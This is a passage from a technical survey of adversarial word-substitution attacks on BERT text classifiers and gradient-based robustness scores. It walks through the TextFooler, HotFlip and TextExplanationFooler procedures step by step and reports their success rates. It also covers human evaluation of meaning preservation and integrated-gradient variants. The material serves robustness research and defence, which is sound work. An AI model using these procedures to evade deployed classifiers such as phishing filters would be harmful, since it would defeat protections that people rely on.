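| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

On average, each source supplies fewer than one synonym in the right sense. This is partly because each list has a fixed length of 30 nearest neighbours, and few words have that many synonyms. WordNet is also a strict reference, and some words in the last column may be acceptable in context. Still, an attack that uses these lists depends heavily on the filters it applies afterwards.

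### How TextFooler combines the filters

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, chains several filters together. It needs only the classifier's output scores and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out words such as "the" and "when".
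2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, subject to a minimum cosine similarity.
3. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
4. Insert each remaining candidate into the text. Convert the old and new versions into one vector each with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network for this purpose, and discard candidates whose cosine similarity falls below a threshold.
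5. If any surviving candidate flips the label, choose the one that leaves the text most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and continue with the next word.

The attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6% by replacing 13.9% of the words. On AG News, a news-topic dataset, it replaced 22.0% of the words and cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%.

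The sentence filter removes some bad candidates. In the phrase "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" when the filter was off and with "affective" when it was on. But "affective" isn't a good synonym either, and a simple calculation suggests why so many poor replacements pass. If an encoder just averages the word vectors, and all the vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, then replacing one word in 15 with an unrelated word leaves a similarity of 14/15, or 0.93. This is above TextFooler's threshold of 0.878, which is applied to a window of 15 words around the change. In a text of 45 words, five unrelated replacements would still leave a similarity of 0.89.

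Chiang and Lee found similar behaviour in the Universal Sentence Encoder, although it is more sophisticated than an average. When they replaced between one and ten words in news items, the similarity after antonym swaps closely followed the similarity after synonym swaps. Even swapping in random common words mostly left similarity above 0.80, while attacks often set the threshold around 0.85 or lower. Other encoders behaved similarly.

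TextFooler's published algorithm also compares each new version with the previous one, so small changes can accumulate. With the averaging encoder and a 45-word text, each swap has a similarity of 0.98 to the version before it, but after 15 swaps the similarity to the original is only 0.67. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares each version with the original text instead, then varies the thresholds. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the same two BERT classifiers.

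| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original text | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original text | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The original sentence filter hardly affected the attack's success rate. Making the filter compare against the right text lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points on AG News and 41 on Yelp, with no change to either classifier. Such details can easily differ between a paper and its software. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's word threshold, but several later papers that test the attack give 0.5. Papers that report adversarial accuracy should therefore also report the thresholds their software actually applied.

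### Do the filters preserve meaning?

Jin and colleagues asked people to check their examples, with two judges for each task. On 100 altered film-review sentences, the judges' labels agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time. The judges also rated each pair of sentences as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. These ratings averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue that asking raters about similarity inflates the ratings, because two texts that differ in a few words look similar even if their meanings differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and an older attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70.

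They then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added an automatic grammar checker. With these settings, the ratings on three review datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. A classifier with 90.9% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews would therefore have an adversarial accuracy of about 14% under the original settings and about 78% under the new ones.

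The word threshold accounts for most of this drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two filters, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence threshold gave 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check gave 15.0%. They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over GeneticAttack came from its looser filters. With identical filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

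A strict word threshold, however, favours other forms of the same word over true synonyms. Chiang and Lee measured how well the similarity of counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from other substitutes, with a score of 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Antonyms scored 0.980 and synonyms in the wrong sense 0.627. Other forms of the same word scored 0.433, meaning they tend to be closer to the original than its true synonyms are. One such swap, "film" to "films", is the only change in an example that Morris and colleagues show, and it flipped the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

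Such swaps barely alter the meaning, so the better ratings are plausible, but the swaps mostly test whether a classifier handles odd inflections. The grammar checker doesn't reliably remove them. When Chiang and Lee added an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per sentence to 1,039 correct sentences, the checker found only 0.97 errors per sentence.

Hauser and colleagues examined individual word substitutions made by four attacks. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 pairs of text fragments with the changed word highlighted, and five workers rated each pair from 1 to 7 on whether the change preserved the meaning. They counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

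| Attack | Source of candidates | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Share above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence threshold and the worst ratings. Sentence similarity evidently can't make up for poor candidates.

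To judge whole attacks, they assumed that an attack is valid only if every substitution in it is valid, and that substitutions are independent. If each substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of words the attacks actually changed, they estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

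They think this estimate overstates the share of valid attacks, since readers would probably be less willing to accept several changes at once. But valid substitutions could cluster in texts whose words have easy synonyms, which would raise the share above the estimate. The criterion is also stricter than classification requires, since a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly favourable.

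Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured labels and meaning separately. Their 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words from three sentiment datasets, including texts altered by nine attacks. Participants gave altered texts the correct label 71.9% of the time, compared with 88.8% for unaltered texts. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the error on altered texts, and the rest would occur without them.

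Participants gave TextFooler's texts the correct label 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than the originals. For BAE and CLARE, which both take candidates from masked language models, the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Yet the same participants rated TextFooler's preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. TextFooler often damages the meaning but usually leaves the sentiment recognisable. This largely reconciles the studies, because the attack does poorly by the standard of Hauser and colleagues but fairly well when judged by label preservation.

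Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words an attack changed and whether people gave the correct label. Limiting the number of changes therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Larger changes did make texts less clear and more suspicious. Participants suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

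Some evidence favors automatic scores more. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that its automatic similarity score generally agreed with human ratings of how well the attacks preserved meaning. Hauser and colleagues also found that substitutions with higher word or sentence similarity were more likely to be valid, and they object that thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 reject many substitutions that people accept. A score can rank attacks well enough on average but still be too noisy to accept or reject individual words.

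### Language models as judges

Some recent work uses large language models to propose or judge substitute words. One attack compared in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) asks a language model to insert synonyms while keeping the meaning, and repeats the request up to twenty times if the label doesn't change. Another method in the comparison still uses counter-fitted vectors.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studies attacks on language models that review scientific papers. It measures how similar two texts are in meaning with BERTScore, which compares the contextual embeddings of their tokens. TextFooler's changes scored 0.9885, far better than the human ratings above would suggest. But the attack changed only about 8% of the characters, and unchanged words mostly match themselves, so a high score was likely whatever the new words meant.

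*perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites texts for robustness tests, instead prompts the language model Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether two texts mean the same. The evaluation collects three answers for each of 313 pairs. It also records the edit distance, because nearly identical texts are easy to accept. Rewrites by a language model had a median distance of up to 0.52, and the judge still mostly accepted them as the same question. It tended to reject versions that only added a passage before the original, which shows that its judgment depends on what counts as part of the message.

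This approach can in principle catch an antonym that a sentence encoder would miss. But agreement between the three answers is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model ran at temperature zero, where its answers barely vary. A harder test would give the model the pairs that the encoders got wrong, such as antonyms and synonyms in the wrong sense, and compare its answers with people's.

### Why a defence may cover more than paraphrases

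A substitution set that is too loose for a fair test can still be useful for a defence. If a classifier keeps the correct label under every combination of substitutions from a large set, it also keeps it under every combination from any subset, so the defender doesn't need to decide exactly which substitutions are valid.

Attackers also don't always need good prose. Morris and colleagues mention people who share documents illegally, whose readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind as long as it still makes sense. Dyrmishi and colleagues agree that different threats call for different criteria, but point out that awkward wording can reveal that an email is a phishing attempt.

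Covering a broad set need not reduce accuracy much either. Hauser and colleagues added training texts in which words were replaced with random substitutes from a loose counter-fitted set. Accuracy on unaltered text rose by about 0.2 points on AG News and fell by about 0.2 points on Yelp, while TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

A broad set of substitutes becomes harmful when it includes words that change the correct label. If the set for "good" contains "bad", a classifier that is fully robust on "the food was good" must give "the food was bad" the same label, so one of the two labels will be wrong. A meaningless substitute, such as "diction" for "expressive", doesn't create this conflict because it doesn't make the opposite label correct. Defences can therefore tolerate clumsy or meaningless substitutes much better than antonyms.

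Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so nearly half of its labels for altered reviews like those from BAE and CLARE would contradict readers' judgments. That favours counter-fitted vectors over masked language models as a source of candidate words.

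## Computing integrated and smoothed gradients on text

The formulas for integrated and smoothed gradients need an input that varies continuously, a baseline, a path and a source of noise, none of which is obvious for a sentence. A substitution set determines only which word changes count, so these choices remain open. Different choices can give very different results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence and two others give it the lowest, all for the same BERT classifier.

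### One score per word

Programs usually look up a token's embedding, and a lookup has no derivative. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on automated prompt search, explains that multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the embedding matrix gives the same embedding and is differentiable. If $E$ is the embedding matrix and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is $Eg$, which has one entry per vocabulary word.

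With the earlier embeddings of "good" (0.9, 0.1), "fine" (0.8, 0.2) and "bad" (−0.7, 0.1), and with $g$ = (2, 1), the one-hot gradient is (1.9, 1.8, −1.3). Replacing "good" with "fine" should lower the output by about 0.1, and replacing it with "bad" by about 3.2.

The one-hot gradient organizes the information in the embedding gradient by word, without adding any. Its overall size is a poor robustness score because it includes the entry for "bad", a word that a sentiment classifier should respond to. Only the differences between the current word's entry and the entries for words in its substitution set matter for robustness.

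The embedding gradient has hundreds of coordinates per token, which must be combined into a single score. Suppose a token has two coordinates, with derivatives 3 and −3. Their mean is 0, the sum of their absolute values is 6, and their Euclidean length (the L2 norm) is about 4.2. If both embedding coordinates are 0.5, the dot product of the gradient with the embedding (gradient times input) is 0.

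To compare these options, Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial tokens into some training texts so that these tokens alone decided the label. Models trained on this data classified test texts containing the tokens with at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. A good attribution method should therefore rank the artificial tokens first.

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient identified the tokens that decided the label with a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across nine combinations of dataset and rule. The mean of the gradient reached only 0.34 to 0.46, and gradient times input 0.29 to 0.59. The ranking changed for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token. Gradient times input was perfect when a single token decided the label. The L2 norm found only about half of the tokens when the rule combined two.

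With integrated gradients, a word's attribution must be the sum of the signed values over its coordinates, because only the signed values add up to the change in output. But positive and negative values can cancel, so a word can have a low attribution even when the output is sensitive to it. If one coordinate contributes 3 and another −3, the word's attribution is 0, yet a substitute that differs only in the first coordinate could change the output considerably.

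Many models also split words into pieces. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) adds up the attributions of the three pieces of "unmotivated", which preserves the total. Adding norms instead would favour words with many pieces. For example, three pieces with norms of 0.3 each would sum to 0.9 and outrank an unsplit word with a norm of 0.8.

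They also found that "not" often received most of the attribution in phrases such as "not lazy". Attacks that skip function words would probably leave "not" alone, so a robustness score should exclude words that the attacker can't change.

Attributions also depend on whether the gradient is taken of the classifier's probabilities or of its logits, the unbounded scores that its last step converts into probabilities. When a prediction is confident, a large change in the logit changes the probability only slightly. In a two-label classifier, a fall in the logit from 5 to 3 covers 40% of the distance to the decision boundary but lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.953. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice of output had little effect on other gradient methods but a large effect on integrated gradients. For BERT with the mask token as the baseline and 100 steps, precision ranged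 from 0.47 to 0.99 with logits and from 0.27 to 0.80 with probabilities.

### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. They also advised developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero.

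This check is essential for a robustness score. Suppose a favourable review has a logit of 4 and the baseline has a logit of 0. By completeness, the attributions add up to 4, and if ten words share the total equally, the sum of squares is 1.6. If the baseline instead has a logit of 3, so that the model already predicts "favourable" there, the attributions add up to only 1 and the sum of squares is 0.1. The classifier and the review are the same, but the second score makes the prediction look much more robust. A neutral baseline in a two-label classifier has a probability of 0.5 rather than 0, which is another reason to use logits.

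Besides the zero vector, the usual baselines are the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts, the embedding of the mask token, and the average of all embeddings. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues against the padding token because its embedding is untrained and may happen to lie close to some words and far from others, whereas the mask token replaces all kinds of words during pretraining.

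He tested this on sentiment classifiers with comprehensiveness, which measures how far the predicted probability falls when the 20% of words with the highest attributions are removed. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, switching the baseline from padding to mask raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT. His log-odds scores, a related measure, also improved, but they are less reliable for this comparison because the evaluation probably also changed the token that replaced removed words. Gradient times input has no baseline, yet its log-odds score for BERT differs between the two conditions (−0.454 and −0.263), although its comprehensiveness barely changed.

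Aghababaei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. The differences between baselines were small, but the mask token was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which tests whether the top-ranked words alone reproduce the prediction. The zero vector also gave outputs closer to zero than the mask token did. With padding and the average embedding, the baseline output depended on text length, so a score using them would partly measure length. Enguehard's experiments also included RoBERTa, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the best baseline.

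One possible reason is that the mask token gets its meaning from pretraining, and fine-tuning a classifier may never use the token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this to explain why another attribution method, LIME, often worked better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token. In their tests of integrated gradients on BERT, the mask token was mostly a better baseline than the zero vector, but even the best configuration did much worse than the L2 norm of the plain gradient.

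Language models that generate text from left to right have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models never learned to treat zero or padding embeddings as missing information. The paper instead uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask embedding represents missing information.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that a zero baseline distorted integrated gradients in a large language model. Gradients close to the baseline were large and dominated the integral, even though the inputs there resembled nothing in the training data. The attributions overstated the early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models, nevertheless found integrated gradients the most reliable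 of the gradient methods it compared. It gives masked and zero embeddings as examples of a baseline. But steering requires identifying useful tokens, not accurately estimating the effect of a word swap.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the attributions over several baselines drawn from the path between the reference and the input. If every point on the path is equally likely as a baseline, a short calculation gives

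$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 a\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\, da$$

The extra factor $a$ gives a gradient one tenth of the way along the path a tenth of the weight of a gradient at the input. This should reduce the problem that *Jacobian Scopes* describes. However, the attributions now add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path, rather than the output change between reference and input.

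Gradients can also be close to zero along the whole path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of a unit that outputs a weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum stays negative from the baseline to the input, every gradient and every attribution is zero. This satisfies completeness, because the output never changes. But the sum at the input may be just below zero, so that an attacker needs only one substitution to make it positive.

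### The path

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists completeness, linearity and symmetry among the axioms that the straight line from baseline to input satisfies. But most points on the line between a word and the mask token are far from any word, and training has not shaped the model's behaviour there.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend each word's path so that it passes near real words. Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) starts at the input word and works towards the baseline:

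1. Among the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space, choose one as the anchor.
2. Keep the anchor's coordinates that lie between those of the input word and those of the baseline.
3. Replace each remaining coordinate with the input word's value, moved $1/m$ of the way towards the baseline, where $m$ is the number of points on the path.
4. Save the resulting point and repeat from the anchor until the path has $m$ points.
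5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next point, and add up the products.

For example, let the input word be (0.8, 0.6), the baseline (0, 0), the anchor (0.5, 0.7) and $m = 4$. The anchor's first coordinate, 0.5, lies between 0 and 0.8, so it stays the same. Its second, 0.7, lies outside the range from 0 to 0.6, so 0.6 − 0.6/4 = 0.45 replaces it. The first point on the path is therefore (0.5, 0.45), which is close to a word but not exactly on one.

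Sanyal and Ren tried two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy takes the neighbour that step 3 would move least, and MaxCount takes the one with the most coordinates already in range. On SST2 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, both rules cut the average distance from path points to the nearest word from 0.344 to about 0.23. DIG beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. People also ranked its explanations higher in a test with 50 sentences from each of two datasets.

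The careful choice of anchors explains only part of DIG's improvement over integrated gradients. For DistilBERT on IMDB film reviews, the log-odds score (lower is better) was −0.446 with integrated gradients, −0.878 with DIG, and −0.834 with a version of DIG that drew anchors at random from the whole vocabulary.

DIG satisfies completeness in theory, but going from 10 to 300 points raised its numerical error from 2.3% to 11.0% of the output change, because more points make the path longer instead of filling it in more densely. With ordinary integrated gradients, the same increase reduced the error from 8.1% to 0.7%. To reduce DIG's error, Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between neighbouring points. Doing this three times on a 30-point path lowered the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the log-odds score got slightly worse.

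Enguehard sees a different problem with the path. Integrated gradients moves all the words at once, so halfway along, the model receives a text in which every word is half itself and half baseline. His Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) moves one word at a time and leaves the others intact. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original text with only that word masked. With $j$ for the coordinate of the embedding, the attribution is

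$$SIG_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\big(\bar{x}^i + a(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)\, da$$

The method repeats this for every word, sums over the coordinates, and divides the results by their overall size. Before the division, completeness holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j SIG_{ij} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

SIG's attributions generally don't sum to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a fully masked text. In the earlier product model, where all three features must be present, SIG gives each feature an attribution of 1, for a total of 3, although the output changes by only 1. In the either-or model, both attributions are 0. Each attribution equals the effect of replacing that feature alone, so SIG describes a single-word attack better than integrated gradients does, but it misses the combined effect of changing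 both features in the either-or model.

The right-hand side of the completeness equation is the drop in the model's output when word $i$ is masked. Computing one exact score per word therefore takes one forward pass per masked word, plus one for the original text. The gradients and the integral are needed only to divide a word's score among its embedding coordinates.

Enguehard's comprehensiveness scores on SST2 show how the path and the baseline interact. Higher is better.

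| Path | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all words (IG) | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Near real words (DIG) | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| One word at a time (SIG) | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Straight line, all words (IG) | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Near real words (DIG) | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| One word at a time (SIG) | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

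DIG beats the straight line only with the padding baseline, so its advantage may come from compensating for a poor baseline, as Enguehard's results with the mask token suggest. He also shows that a path may double back, so the coordinate adjustments in steps 2 and 3 aren't strictly necessary. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another path near real words and report better results than existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment classification and question answering. It would be worth testing their method with different baselines too, to see whether its advantage depends on that choice.

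SIG does best in the table and hardly depends on the baseline, but the comprehensiveness test is biased towards it. The test measures the drop in probability when words are removed, and SIG ranks words by the drop from masking each one. Aghababaei and colleagues, who used the zero baseline, found that SIG improved on integrated gradients only in comprehensiveness on texts of up to ten tokens.

### The noise

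*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings rather than to the one-hot vectors, and *GrAInS* defines the smoothed gradient for language models in the same way. This is easy to compute, but the standard deviation of the noise has no linguistic meaning. Smilkov and colleagues could express the noise level for images as a share of the pixel range, but embedding coordinates have no comparable range.

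Suppose embeddings have 768 coordinates, the nearest substitute for a word is at distance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate. The noise vector then has a typical length of 0.05 × √768, or about 1.4, so the noisy copy lies further from the word than the substitute does. But the copy has typically moved only about 0.05 in the direction of the substitute. Almost all of the noise is in directions that no substitution would take. A larger standard deviation increases the movement in both kinds of direction, so it doesn't solve the problem.

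The alternative, as with categorical data, is resampling, which for text means replacing words at random. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) does this to estimate gradients when attacking a model that accepts only real tokens. It samples a word's nearest neighbours and uses the differences between their embeddings and the word's own in place of Gaussian noise. *SAFER* (2020) averages a classifier's predictions over copies of the text in which each word is replaced by a random draw from its neighbour set, and the same sampling would work for averaging gradients. If the neighbour sets match the attacker's, every perturbed copy uses only words that the attacker could use.

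The replacement rate again has to suit the attacker's budget. If every set contains ten words including the original, and each is equally likely, about 90% of the words change in each copy. The average then covers texts with far more changes than an attacker limited to five words out of 45 could make. A rate of 11% would suit that attacker better. The gradient at a position also refers to different words in different copies, so to estimate the effect of replacing the original word, the calculation should keep that word in place and vary the others.

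Continuous noise has the advantage of permitting mathematical guarantees. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average attributions over points drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. They prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged attributions before and after any sufficiently small change to the input. The bound depends on how much the balls around the original and changed inputs overlap. They tested it on images.

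Their formula gives only a weak guarantee for word swaps. If a swap moves one 768-coordinate embedding by a tenth of the ball's radius, and the noise affects only that word, the balls share about 17% of their volume. If the noise affects all the words of a 45-token text, the input has 34,560 coordinates and the overlap is practically zero. The guaranteed cosine similarity then can't exceed 0.45. A much larger radius would restore the overlap, but smoothing would then average over points even further from real text.

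### Text length and embedding scale

If a logit of 1 is spread evenly over the words, the sum of squared attributions is 1/45, or 0.022, for a 45-word text and 0.0011 for a 919-word text. Whether to correct for this effect of length depends on the attack. The longer text is safer if the attacker may replace five words, since five words carry 0.5% of its total attribution instead of 11%. If the attacker may replace 10% of the words, both texts are equally exposed. Both cases can be handled by summing the largest attributions, up to the number of words the attacker may replace, and dividing by the distance to the decision boundary.

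Enguehard divides the attributions by their overall size, which works well for ranking the words within a text but removes information that a robustness score needs. The attributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.08, 0.01, 0.01) become identical, although the second text's label may be much harder to flip.

The scale of the embeddings can also distort a score. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 leaves the classifier's output unchanged for every text, but it makes the gradient with respect to the embeddings ten times smaller and the squared gradient a hundred times smaller. The L2 norm that ranked tokens well within one BERT model therefore can't be compared between models without a correction. A training penalty on this norm could also fall without any gain in robustness, just because the embeddings grow.

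Scores that multiply the gradient by a difference between embeddings don't have this problem, because the difference grows by the same factor by which the gradient shrinks. This applies to integrated gradients, provided the baseline is rescaled too, and to differences between one-hot gradients. Gaussian noise also has to be rescaled, or the smoothed gradient will average over a smaller region relative to the embeddings.

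### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, make the same kind of estimate as in the weekday example, to predict how much a specific substitution would raise the loss. They represent a swap of token $a$ for token $b$ as a vector with −1 at the entry for $a$ and 1 at the entry for $b$. Multiplying it by the one-hot gradient gives

$$L(x') - L(x) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}} = g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

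Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the original embedding. One forward pass and one backward pass produce estimates for every possible swap at every position. To make several changes, HotFlip applies a swap, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping a few of the most promising versions at each stage.

The estimate worked well for changes to single characters. On news items, HotFlip caused misclassifications with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of cases. For whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. They could produce only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. These rules probably account for much of the drop, so the figure is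 weak evidence of how accurate the estimate is for words.

The assumption of linear change can fail badly. For example, suppose the swap moves a one-dimensional embedding $e$ from 0 to 1, and $F(e) = e - e^2$. The derivative is $1 - 2e$, which equals 1 at the starting point, so the estimated change is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The true change is $F(1) - F(0) = 0$, because the function rises to 0.25 at $e = 0.5$ and then falls back to 0.

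The opposite error, underestimating the change, is worse for a robustness score. For $F(e) = e^2$, the derivative at 0 is 0, so the estimated change is also 0, while the true change is 1. A classifier can therefore have a small gradient at every training text and still change its output sharply at the nearest substitutes.

Averaging the gradients at both ends corrects the first example. The derivative of $e - e^2$ is 1 at 0 and −1 at 1, so the average is 0 and the predicted change is 0. This is exact because the derivative of a quadratic function is linear. For $e^3$, the derivatives at the ends are 0 and 3, so the predicted change is 1.5, but the actual change is 1. Integrated gradients from the original word to the substitute would give the exact change for any smooth function, given enough steps. They would also remove the need to choose a baseline that represents missing information.

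A forward pass with the substitute in place gives the exact change. Gradients save computation when one backward pass covers many candidates, so it is practical to use them to make a shortlist and then test each shortlisted candidate with a forward pass. *ADAPT* describes a prompt-search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, that selects candidates by their one-hot gradients, runs a forward pass for each and keeps the best. The shortlist can still omit a damaging swap with a low estimate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models handle badly, restricts the search to tokens near the current one, where the estimate is more accurate. Substitution sets often restrict the search in the same way, but words that are close in counter-fitted vectors may not be close in the classifier's own embeddings.

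### Forward and backward passes

The table gives the number of passes for a text of 45 words, each a single token with ten substitutes.

| Computation | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip estimates for all 450 swaps | 1 | 1 |
| HotFlip estimates, then an exact check of the best 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Smoothed gradient, 20 copies | 20 | 20 |
| DIG, 30 points | 30 | 30 |
| Masking each word in turn | 46 | 0 |
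| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| SIG, 10 steps per word | 450 | 450 |
| Exact effect of all 450 swaps | 451 | 0 |
| Gradients at both ends of all 450 swaps | 451 | 451 |

DIG also has to search the neighbours of every word at every point on the path. The search can run for all words at once, but each point depends on the previous one. A graphics processor can run many of the other passes in parallel if it has enough memory.

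SIG becomes slow on long texts, because both the number of words and the time each pass takes grow. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds per short tweet for integrated gradients and 4.66 seconds for SIG. Enguehard needed about five days to apply SIG to 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics card, or about 3.6 minutes per review. He found that SIG with ten steps per word still had higher comprehensiveness on SST2 than integrated gradients with 250 steps (0.373 against 0.352).

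Adding steps to integrated gradients mostly reduces numerical error. In Enguehard's test with BERT, going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the gap between the attributions' total and the output change from 0.304 to 0.055, but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352. Aghababaei and colleagues also saw almost no difference in comprehensiveness between 50 and 1,000 steps, although they chose 300 to keep the numerical error low. Fifty steps may therefore be enough for ranking words, while a score that compares the total attribution with the distance to the decision boundary needs the smaller error that more steps provide.

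## Scoring how stable a text classifier's explanations are

Some measures for text already combine attributions with semantic similarity. They compare the attributions of two similar texts, so they score attribution robustness, not prediction robustness, but they can still inform the design of a gradient-based score for text. These measures require a distance between two texts and another between two lists of attributions, both of which have proved hard to define.

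### TextExplanationFooler as a test

Ivankay and colleagues named the attack that replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton" TextExplanationFooler (TEF). They use it to estimate how far a classifier's attributions can move while the label stays the same. With $A(s)$ for the list of attributions of a text $s$ and $d$ for a distance between two such lists, their measure of attribution robustness is

$$r(s) = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}}\; d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)$$

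where $\tilde{s}$ can be any admissible altered text that the classifier labels the same way as $s$. The distance is $d = (1 - \text{PCC})/2$, where PCC is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It is 0 for perfectly correlated attributions, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for exactly opposite ones. The correlation of −0.07 in the Romanian news item gives a distance of 0.535, so the robustness at that text is at most 0.465.

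Checking every altered text is impossible, so TEF uses a greedy search:

1. Set each word's embedding to zero in turn, recompute the attributions, and rank the words by how far the attributions move.
2. For the highest-ranked word that isn't a function word, collect its 15 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors and discard those with a different part of speech.
3. Insert each remaining candidate and discard any that changes the label. Keep the one that moves the attributions furthest from those of the original text.
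4. Continue with the next word until the share of replaced words reaches a limit.

The search needs only the model's outputs and attributions, not access to its internals, but it needs a new set of attributions for every candidate. For a 45-word text, the ranking takes 46 sets, and trying 15 candidates for each of five words takes another 75. With 50-step integrated gradients, these 121 sets require about 6,000 forward and 6,000 backward passes.

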